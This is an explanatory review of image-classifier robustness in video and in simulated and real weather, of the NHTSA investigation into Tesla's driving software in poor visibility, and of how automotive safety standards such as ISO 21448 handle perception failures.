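Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took 56,209 frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a large collection of clips that show objects in natural settings. For each chosen frame, they also extracted five frames before it and five after it, at 15 frames per second, so the furthest was a third of a second away. If x is the chosen frame, x′ a neighbour and y the correct label, their measure is

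Pr[ f(x′) = y | f(x) = y ]

This is the probability that the network classifies the neighbouring frame correctly, given that it classified the chosen frame correctly. Unlike consistency, it uses the correct label.

The test covered 12 network designs, each trained in two ways. Networks pretrained on ImageNet classified 83.9% to 88.7% of the chosen frames correctly, compared with 72.5% to 80.4% for networks trained only on the video frames. Networks were less likely to classify both frames in a pair correctly when the frames were further apart in time. More accurate networks were generally more stable.

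Gu and colleagues also measured the largest change in any single pixel value between frames a fifteenth of a second apart. It averaged 213 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas research on adversarial attacks typically allows a change of at most 16. Among the pairs where a network was right on the first frame and wrong on the second, fewer than 0.01% stayed within that limit. A proof that a network withstands every pixel change of up to 16 would therefore cover almost none of these errors.

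Stability in video correlated strongly with stability under some simple edits. Across the 24 trained networks, the correlation was 0.97 for small crop shifts and 0.96 for changes in colour saturation, but only 0.65 for Gaussian noise, 0.50 for blur and −0.10 for pixelation. Gu and colleagues suggest using shifts and colour changes as substitutes when no suitable video is available. But part of the correlation probably reflects accuracy alone, because the networks differed widely in accuracy and the more accurate ones did better on both kinds of test.

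A more basic weakness is that nobody looked at the neighbouring frames. If the camera swung quickly or a dog turned its head away, the second frame may have been harder for a person to classify too.

### Frames that people judged alike

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, drew one frame at random from each of several thousand videos and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained annotators then compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one. They marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a significant change of background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that appeared in only one frame.

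The annotators saw one pair at a time, because people can overlook large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They then reviewed all the doubtful pairs together and kept a pair only if a strict majority called it similar. This left about 81% of the pairs, which formed two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, with 3,139 chosen frames and a median of 20 similar frames for each. For YTBB-Robust, which came from the same YouTube collection that Gu and colleagues used, the annotators also had to complete the labels of 41% of the chosen frames.

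For worst-case accuracy, a scene counts as correct only if the network classifies every similar frame correctly. The table gives accuracy on the chosen frames and on the worst frames.

| Network and training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, chosen | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst | YTBB-Robust, chosen | YTBB-Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with added JPEG compression | 68.8% | 53.2% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
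| ResNeXt-101, trained against adversarial attacks | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-50, further trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |

Every network lost accuracy, and the best one lost 14.6 points on the first set and 8.2 on the second. The paper's summary gives a median loss of 10 points on YTBB-Robust, but most of the losses in its full results are between 13 and 17. So the networks give different labels to pictures within many small groups of unedited pictures that people consider alike.

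Human review reduced the accuracy loss only slightly. On the unreviewed frames, ResNet-152 lost 16.2 and 10.0 points, so fast motion and wrong labels don't explain most of the errors. The reviewed frames judged similar still differed by varying amounts, though, and errors among them became more common as the time between frames grew.

Azulay and Weiss argue that unfamiliar framing causes instability. If so, training on the same kind of footage should reduce it, and the results partly support this. After further training on video frames, ResNet-50 kept 90% of its accuracy on the worst frames of YTBB-Robust, up from 77%. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the share rose only from 78% to 81%.

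Video compression could also be a cause, since it damages some frames more than others. Shankar and colleagues tested this indirectly with networks trained on noisy, blurred or JPEG-compressed pictures. These networks lost about as much accuracy as the others, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because video compression produces different artefacts from JPEG. In unedited footage, movement, lighting and compression all change at once, so researchers can't remove one of them to see whether the error disappears.

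### Average frames and worst frames

Shankar and colleagues report that the best networks tested by Gu and colleagues lost only about 3% of accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. They attribute the difference from their own results mainly to how accuracy was measured, because Gu and colleagues averaged over the neighbouring frames instead of taking the worst one.

Together, the two figures suggest the same pattern as the one-pixel tests, in which most pictures are stable and a minority fail repeatedly. If a network failed independently on 3% of frames, it would get at least one of 20 frames wrong in 46% of scenes. ResNet-152's loss of 8.2 points on YTBB-Robust corresponds to only about 9% of the scenes that it classified correctly at first. The comparison is rough because the networks and frames were not identical in the two studies.

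Video is useful for estimating a failure probability because the footage contains two-pixel shifts and exposure changes in their natural proportions, so the tester doesn't have to guess how often one occurs compared with the other. However, those proportions are specific to the camera that made the recording, so hand-held YouTube clips are a poor guide to the variation in footage from a camera mounted behind a windscreen.

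### Detectors in video

Shankar and colleagues also tested three object detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, replacing each chosen frame with the similar frame on which the detector did worst. Average precision fell from 62.8 to 48.8 for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and from 79.4 to 63.7 for R-FCN, a stronger detector. In one example, a detector labelled a fox correctly in the chosen frame but called it a sheep in a nearby one.

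Faster R-CNN also misplaced boxes. When only the position of the box counted, its score still fell by 12.4 points, from 76.6 to 64.2. In two other examples, an aeroplane and a motorcycle got both misplaced boxes and wrong labels. For a self-driving car, a misplaced box may be worse than a wrong label, since the planner will still brake for a bus labelled "lorry" if the box is in the right place.

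A system that processes video can combine several frames, so an error in one frame need not affect what the car does. This protection depends on how the errors are spread over time, but a worst-frame score is the same whether one frame is misclassified or ten in a row are.

### Whether corruption scores predict natural robustness

Collecting and checking real footage is slow, so it would help if scores on simulated corruptions predicted how well a network performs under natural variation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the process used for the original ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but every ordinary network does worse on ImageNetV2.

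A more accurate network usually also does better on the new photographs, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. Let acc₁ be a network's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. They fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary networks, which gives the expected acc₂ for any acc₁. A network's effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Suppose ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard test set typically score 68% on the new one. A network that scores 80% and 71% then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points, while one that scores 80% and 68% has none, no matter how well it does on ImageNet-C.

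Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average over all corruptions, but training on brightness changes or blur did not make networks much more robust to the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

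More training data helped slightly in several cases. The best result came from a network trained on 300 million additional pictures, which reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same pictures showed no improvement.

Taori and colleagues also tested their models on the two video sets. Networks trained against adversarial attacks had clearly positive effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But this training lowered accuracy so much that ResNet-50s trained this way averaged 8.5 points less on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust than a ResNet-50 trained without it. Only one of the models trained on more data combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness in video. After Taori and colleagues controlled for accuracy, robustness to colour changes was only weakly related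 to stability in video, whereas Gu and colleagues had found high correlations.

Gains from artificial edits can, however, carry over to some unedited pictures. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which also does well on ImageNet-C, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Perhaps this is because renditions, like the edits, change an object's texture while preserving its shape.

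All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of a current model. The method of comparison is still useful. If a vendor reports a higher score under simulated fog, its network may only be more accurate in general, and subtracting the expected score would show whether that is the case.

### Simulated and real weather

ImageNetV2, like ImageNet, consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so the weak correlation doesn't show whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. A direct test would run the same detector on simulated and real versions of the same weather.

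In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, training on stylised pictures helped much less in real snow than under simulated corruptions. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the simulated result averages 15 corruptions and the real one comes from a different dataset. They are still a reason not to assume that an improvement in simulated weather will carry over in full to real weather.

Real weather makes the causes of failure harder to separate. Mahin and colleagues found that detectors trained on clear days can do much worse at night, but night pictures usually differ from daytime ones in traffic, headlight glare and motion blur from longer exposures, as well as in brightness. A simulation can add fog to a street without moving any of the cars, whereas real foggy and clear pictures of the same street are taken at different times, so other parts of the scene change too.

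### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software, prompted by four crashes in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA set out to learn whether FSD can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. The suspected defect is in this software.

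By the end of the investigation's first stage in March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

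Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 the regulator still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

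NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which raised the number of vehicles covered from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million and added six more recent incidents. According to Transport Topics, the upgrade could give the regulator a basis for seeking a recall. The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July that gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The investigation appeared to still be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

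The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The investigation is therefore narrower than an inquiry into bad weather, and it may exclude ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

Answers to some of the regulator's requests would provide information that corruption benchmarks don't. The regulator asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for the visibility range or fog density if Tesla knows it. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and how often that software was right and wrong.

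### From a crash back to a classification

These cases are good evidence that glare and dust can degrade a camera system's perception enough to contribute to a crash. They seldom isolate a single changed classification, because the camera's exposure, the detector, the tracking of objects over time, the warning software and the driver also affect whether glare leads to a crash. In 2024 Tesla also changed the warning itself, switching the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime, and the regulator has asked why.

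A detector can miss a vehicle without showing the kind of instability that the one-pixel tests measure. If thick dust hides a lorry completely, the detector may miss it in every frame, and no small change to the picture would make it detectable. "Lost track of" comes closer to describing a changed output, but the public documents don't include the detector's frame-by-frame output. An engineer with the crash video could rerun the network on it, reducing the glare step by step to find the point at which the network detects the lorry. The regulator has asked Tesla for the videos, although the company can request confidential treatment for what it submits.

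The number of relevant Tesla crashes is uncertain, which makes it hard to use field evidence to estimate the real frequencies that laboratory tests lack. Tesla told the regulator, NHTSA, that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The Office of Senator Markey points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so some of the worst cases may never reach Tesla's automatic records. Outsiders can learn even less because the federal records are redacted. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's two driving systems was reportedly in use, but nothing ties these crashes to poor visibility.

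Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of miles driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but not for the miles driven in fog, dust or glare. The cars' own software would be an unreliable source for that figure, since its suspected defect is a failure to detect poor visibility.

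## Safety standards: triggering conditions compared with measured sensitivity

Carmakers are supposed to identify conditions such as glare and dust before they cause a crash. The international standard for this work is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers insufficiencies in the system itself, such as missing a pedestrian hidden by rain, and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, it excludes deliberate attacks, so a pattern designed to fool a camera is outside its scope.

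### From rain to a missed pedestrian

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) set out the chain of causes on which the standard rests. For a car that should brake for a pedestrian in heavy rain, the chain runs as follows:

1. The functional insufficiency is a weakness that the system has all along. In this case, the detector often misses people in low-contrast pictures. The weakness can also lie in the specification, for example if engineers chose a detection range that is too short for the roads where the car will drive.
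2. The triggering condition is a condition of the scene that activates the weakness. Heavy rain lowers the contrast, and the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat.
3. The hazardous behaviour is the resulting error of the whole car, which doesn't brake.
4. Harm follows only if the pedestrian is in the car's path and nobody reacts in time.

The manufacturer first lists hazardous behaviours, rates the harm they could cause and decides how much risk is acceptable. Its engineers then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate how often these would lead to the hazardous behaviour. If the risk is too high, they improve the system or restrict its use, for example by disabling it in heavy rain. Once the estimate is acceptable, they test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and evaluate the remaining risk, and they keep searching after the cars are on the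 road.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Before anyone tests the car in rain, the missed pedestrian is an unknown hazardous scenario. Identifying the hazard makes the scenario known, and mitigating the hazard moves the scenario to the known area that is not hazardous, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) explains. The fourth area contains harmless scenarios that nobody has thought of. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas.

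### "Heavy rain" and a one-pixel shift

Engineers usually describe triggering conditions in scene terms, such as "heavy rain" or "low sun". According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), the 2019 version of the standard took triggers such as poor weather into account but did not specify how to test perception for them.

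Measured sensitivity is much more specific than a triggering condition. Whether a network misses a pedestrian can depend on the density of the rain, the light, the blur from a wet lens and the individual picture, so two teams could both test "heavy rain" and reach different conclusions. Testing only the heaviest rain wouldn't be enough either, because a milder corruption can reduce accuracy more than a stronger one. Vision-language models, for example, lost more accuracy under mild glass blur than under strong glass blur.

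A one-pixel shift in clear weather could meet the definition of a triggering condition if a pedestrian's exact position on the pixel grid helps to cause a missed detection and the car then fails to brake. But such shifts don't fit naturally in a list of triggering conditions, because an engineer can't list every alignment of every pedestrian. A manufacturer can restrict the car to dry weather, but it can't restrict the car to favourable alignments because ordinary driving produces all of them.

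Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, a particular pattern of noise or an overall appearance of the scene that is hard to describe. Showing that rain caused a miss may also require a second picture identical except for the rain, which is often impossible to obtain. This second difficulty hardly arises for shifts, because a program can move a recorded picture by one pixel and run the network again. The test can show that the shift changed the answer for that picture, but it doesn't produce a category an engineer could add to a list of triggering conditions.

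### Acceptable residual risk

A defender of the standard can reply that it requires acceptable residual risk, not uniform behaviour. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes this as a condition on probabilities. Let P(i) be the probability of meeting input i in operation. A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions about where and how the system operates, and G(i) means that the output meets its safety requirement. The system is acceptably safe if

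[Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i) and G(i)] / [Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i)] ≥ AC

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the requirement. Failures may be scattered in any way among neighbouring inputs, as long as their total probability is small enough.

Suppose heavy rain accounts for 5% of the inputs, and a detector fails on 2% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%. Failure is 20 times as likely in heavy rain, but nearly half of all failures happen in other conditions. A list that named only heavy rain would omit these failures, which the formula includes.

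The reply is correct about what the standard requires, but someone still has to measure the failure rate. Burton concedes that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for automated driving, which is also an obstacle to estimating failure probability under random perturbations. He adds that failures aren't equally likely across inputs, so a high pass rate on a sample of tests can be misleading. He recommends combining it with other evidence, including tests of robustness to small changes and checks that catch errors while the system runs.

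Burton also recommends choosing test inputs that cover equivalence classes. The classes spread the tests over different operating conditions but, unlike in ordinary software testing, no single test has to prove that its whole class is safe.

### How many missed frames cause a crash

A detector that misses an object in a single frame seldom causes a crash, because the car can brake harder afterwards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's cause-and-effect model, STEAM, therefore describes errors as sequences over time. Their method, MoSAFE, starts from a crash and works backwards to the error sequences that could cause it.

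In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead. The planned braking is gentle and would stop the car 5 metres short. The detector delivers ten frames a second, and the planned stop takes 150 frames. In the worst case, each missed frame interrupts braking for a tenth of a second. From the equations of motion, they calculate that a crash would require at least 19 missed frames, and a crash in the highest injury class at least 35.

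This simple model leaves out reaction times, which were added for a test with a complete driving program in a detailed simulator. The detector used lidar (laser ranging), and the stop took 56 frames. With reaction times included, the model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each number of misses, 23 misses caused no collisions, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The prediction was therefore cautious by seven frames.

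With limits like these, the pattern of errors matters as much as their average rate. Suppose a detector misses the stationary car in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, 19 or more misses will occur in about one approach in 5,000. If the detector instead always misses one car in 20 and never misses the others, one approach in 20 will exceed the limit. In experiments with small shifts, label changes were concentrated in a minority of pictures, which resembles the second case. But the experiments tested single pictures, so they don't show how long a miss would last during an approach.

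To estimate the risk, Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the expected scenes into groups by factors such as vehicle type, road layout and weather. For each group, testers measure how often a hazardous sequence of misses occurs and multiply that rate by how often such scenes occur in driving. Known triggering conditions can guide the grouping, but testers don't have to prove what caused each miss.

This method allows for a detector performing differently across rainy scenes, but the tested scenes must represent those the car will meet. If the "rain" group contains mostly drizzle, the estimate for heavy rain could be far too low.

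### Searching for missing conditions

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues looked for conditions that experts had left off their list. They used a Bayesian network, in which arrows connect causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect under each combination of its causes. Two experts drew the first version for a lidar detector. In it, whether the detector missed an object depended on reflections, whether something blocked the object and whether the object was partly out of view. Weather affected detection through the state of the road and the light.

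The search then works as follows:

1. A program learns the probabilities from 80% of the recorded data.
2. For each object in the remaining data, it calculates how surprising the outcome is. A missed car in plain view would be surprising, for instance. The p-value is the share of training outcomes that were at least as improbable.
3. It selects the scenes in which more than 5% of the objects have a p-value below 5%.
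4. Experts examine these scenes and suggest conditions that the diagram lacks.
5. The program adds a suggested condition, learns the probabilities again and counts the surprising scenes. If the number falls, the experts decide whether to keep the new condition.

The selection left experts with about 4% of the test scenes to examine. For missed objects, they proposed new conditions in 33 scenes and found no explanation in 29. Adding traffic density reduced the number of surprising scenes by 25% for missed objects and by 50% for blocked views, so the experts accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving raised the number by 29%, and they rejected it. They left the distinction between motorway and city driving undecided because less than 0.5% of the data came from cities.

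The method can extend a list of conditions, but it can't show that the list is complete. Adee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that traffic density might only be a proxy for a third factor. The results also come from lidar, so they don't show what an image classifier would miss. For a camera, a miss caused by pixel alignment could make a scene look surprising, but experts would probably see nothing unusual in it and label it an acceptable random occurrence, as they did with the 29 unexplained scenes.

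### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues applied the SOTIF process to a complete system, a pedestrian emergency-braking program called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects pictures that don't resemble the training data, to keep the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

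The safety case avoids most triggering conditions by restricting when and where SMIRK may operate. SMIRK is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with clean sensors, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. These limits exclude rain, so the engineers didn't need to show how the detector handles it.

They used equivalence classes to choose the driving tests. For example, they divided distance into less than 25 metres, 25 to 50 metres and more than 50 metres. Together with the pedestrian's starting side, appearance, speed and direction and the car's speed, this gave 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios intended to include every pair of classes at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away.

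Borg and colleagues then repeated each scenario with its numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%, and these tests also passed. This is only a modest check of the settings between tested points, because if SMIRK failed at a tenth of the settings around a scenario, a single random test there would still pass nine times in ten. The separate test of the networks on 208,884 simulated frames is stronger evidence, because the frames show moving pedestrians in many closely spaced positions.

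In that test, the safety cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% to 0.015% per picture, but it also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. The increase was very uneven. For the only adult man in the test set, a construction worker, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 67,600 pictures, while for the only adult woman they rose from 74 to 87. A list of weather conditions would not have predicted this difference. The cage may have rejected the construction worker because the training pictures showed three adults in ordinary clothes.

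One requirement is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector should miss the pedestrian at most once. With the safety cage, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses. The safety case counts this as a pass because its results table allows 3%, but the requirement as written allows only 1%.

### Other standards and guidance

Some other standards are more specific about measurements. Hoss and colleagues report that UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires evidence about perception that includes at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects. It doesn't prescribe how to test for them. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping describes test scenarios in words and leaves the examiner to choose and vary the exact parameters, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for a few known settings.

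ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it as guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components, on the quality and completeness of data, and on controlling failures. They would use it to show that a detector stays within a limit, such as the permitted rate of missed frames. ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and one of its parts covers formal methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency was already working on guidance for machine learning in aviation in 2022, according to Borg and colleagues.

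### Changes that people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed a way to turn a scene term such as "frost" into a measurable requirement. Under their proposal, a change that doesn't affect people's ability to recognise an object shouldn't affect the network's either. They tested about 2,000 people to find out how strong a change could be without affecting recognition.

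They started from 50 image transformations in two software collections and compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. This left eight, none of them shifts or rotations: changes in brightness, contrast and colour balance (RGB), random colour changes (colour jitter), defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

The same setting can affect two pictures very differently, since brightening helps in a dark picture and hides detail in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visual change in each picture, using two existing formulas for image quality. One estimates whether people can see the change at all. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), equals 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls towards 0 as information disappears. The visual change is

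Δ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture
Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise

Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose between "car" and "not a car". For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures and their originals, and no one saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues sorted the results by the amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. The table gives these thresholds for how often answers were correct and for how often they matched the answers for the original picture.

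| Transformation | Correct answers unaffected up to | Same answers unaffected up to |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour balance (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.) The thresholds apply only to pictures similar to those tested. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the threshold for correct answers under JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94. A manufacturer with a different camera or a different task would therefore need new tests with people.

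Hu and colleagues turned the thresholds into two requirements:

- Correctness preservation means that average accuracy on pictures altered up to the threshold is at least as high as on the originals.
- Prediction preservation means that the network keeps its original label at least as often over the whole range as it does under the very mildest changes. Testers don't need to know the correct labels to check this.

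None of the 13 pretrained models tested on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 met either requirement with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On ImageNet, it fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, and some models' labels stayed the same slightly more often over the whole range of changes than under the mildest ones.

The ImageNet failures are weak evidence that the models are unreliable, because a model whose true accuracy was exactly the same with and without the change would fail the test 95% of the time. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.6 points. To pass with that standard error, it would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which is impossible when the original score is 99.5%.

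### An average in place of an equivalence class

An example from Hu and colleagues shows that a requirement on average accuracy over a range can't replace an equivalence class. ResNet-50 recognised the car in one of three photographs and in two of six copies with altered brightness. Accuracy was 33% on both sets, so the network met the requirement on average accuracy although it was wrong on most of the pictures.

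In the same example, the network kept its original label for all three of the mildest copies but only five of the six overall, so it failed the second requirement. Prediction preservation tracks each picture individually, which brings it closer to an equivalence class, but it is still an average. Suppose each of 1,000 pictures changes its label in a different narrow band covering 1% of the permitted range. The network keeps 99% of its labels overall, and if it also keeps 99% under the mildest changes, it meets the requirement. Yet no picture keeps the same label across its whole permitted range, and testing each picture once would miss almost every failure.

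The average guarantees uniform performance only if the required value is 100%, because then no setting with a positive probability may fail. Any lower target allows some failures, and the average doesn't show where they are. A tester could apply the requirement separately to ten bands of visual change to find failures concentrated at one strength, but this wouldn't reveal failures concentrated in a few pictures.

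An average over the tolerated range is more useful for judging residual risk, although Hu and colleagues drew the settings with equal probability, and real frost or noise may be distributed differently. Their thresholds also give testers a reasoned basis for choosing the size of the region around a picture, which is often chosen arbitrarily. But VIF is valid only for changes that weaken the local signal or add noise, so testers can't use it to set limits for rotations or shifts. Those would require a different measure and a new experiment with people.
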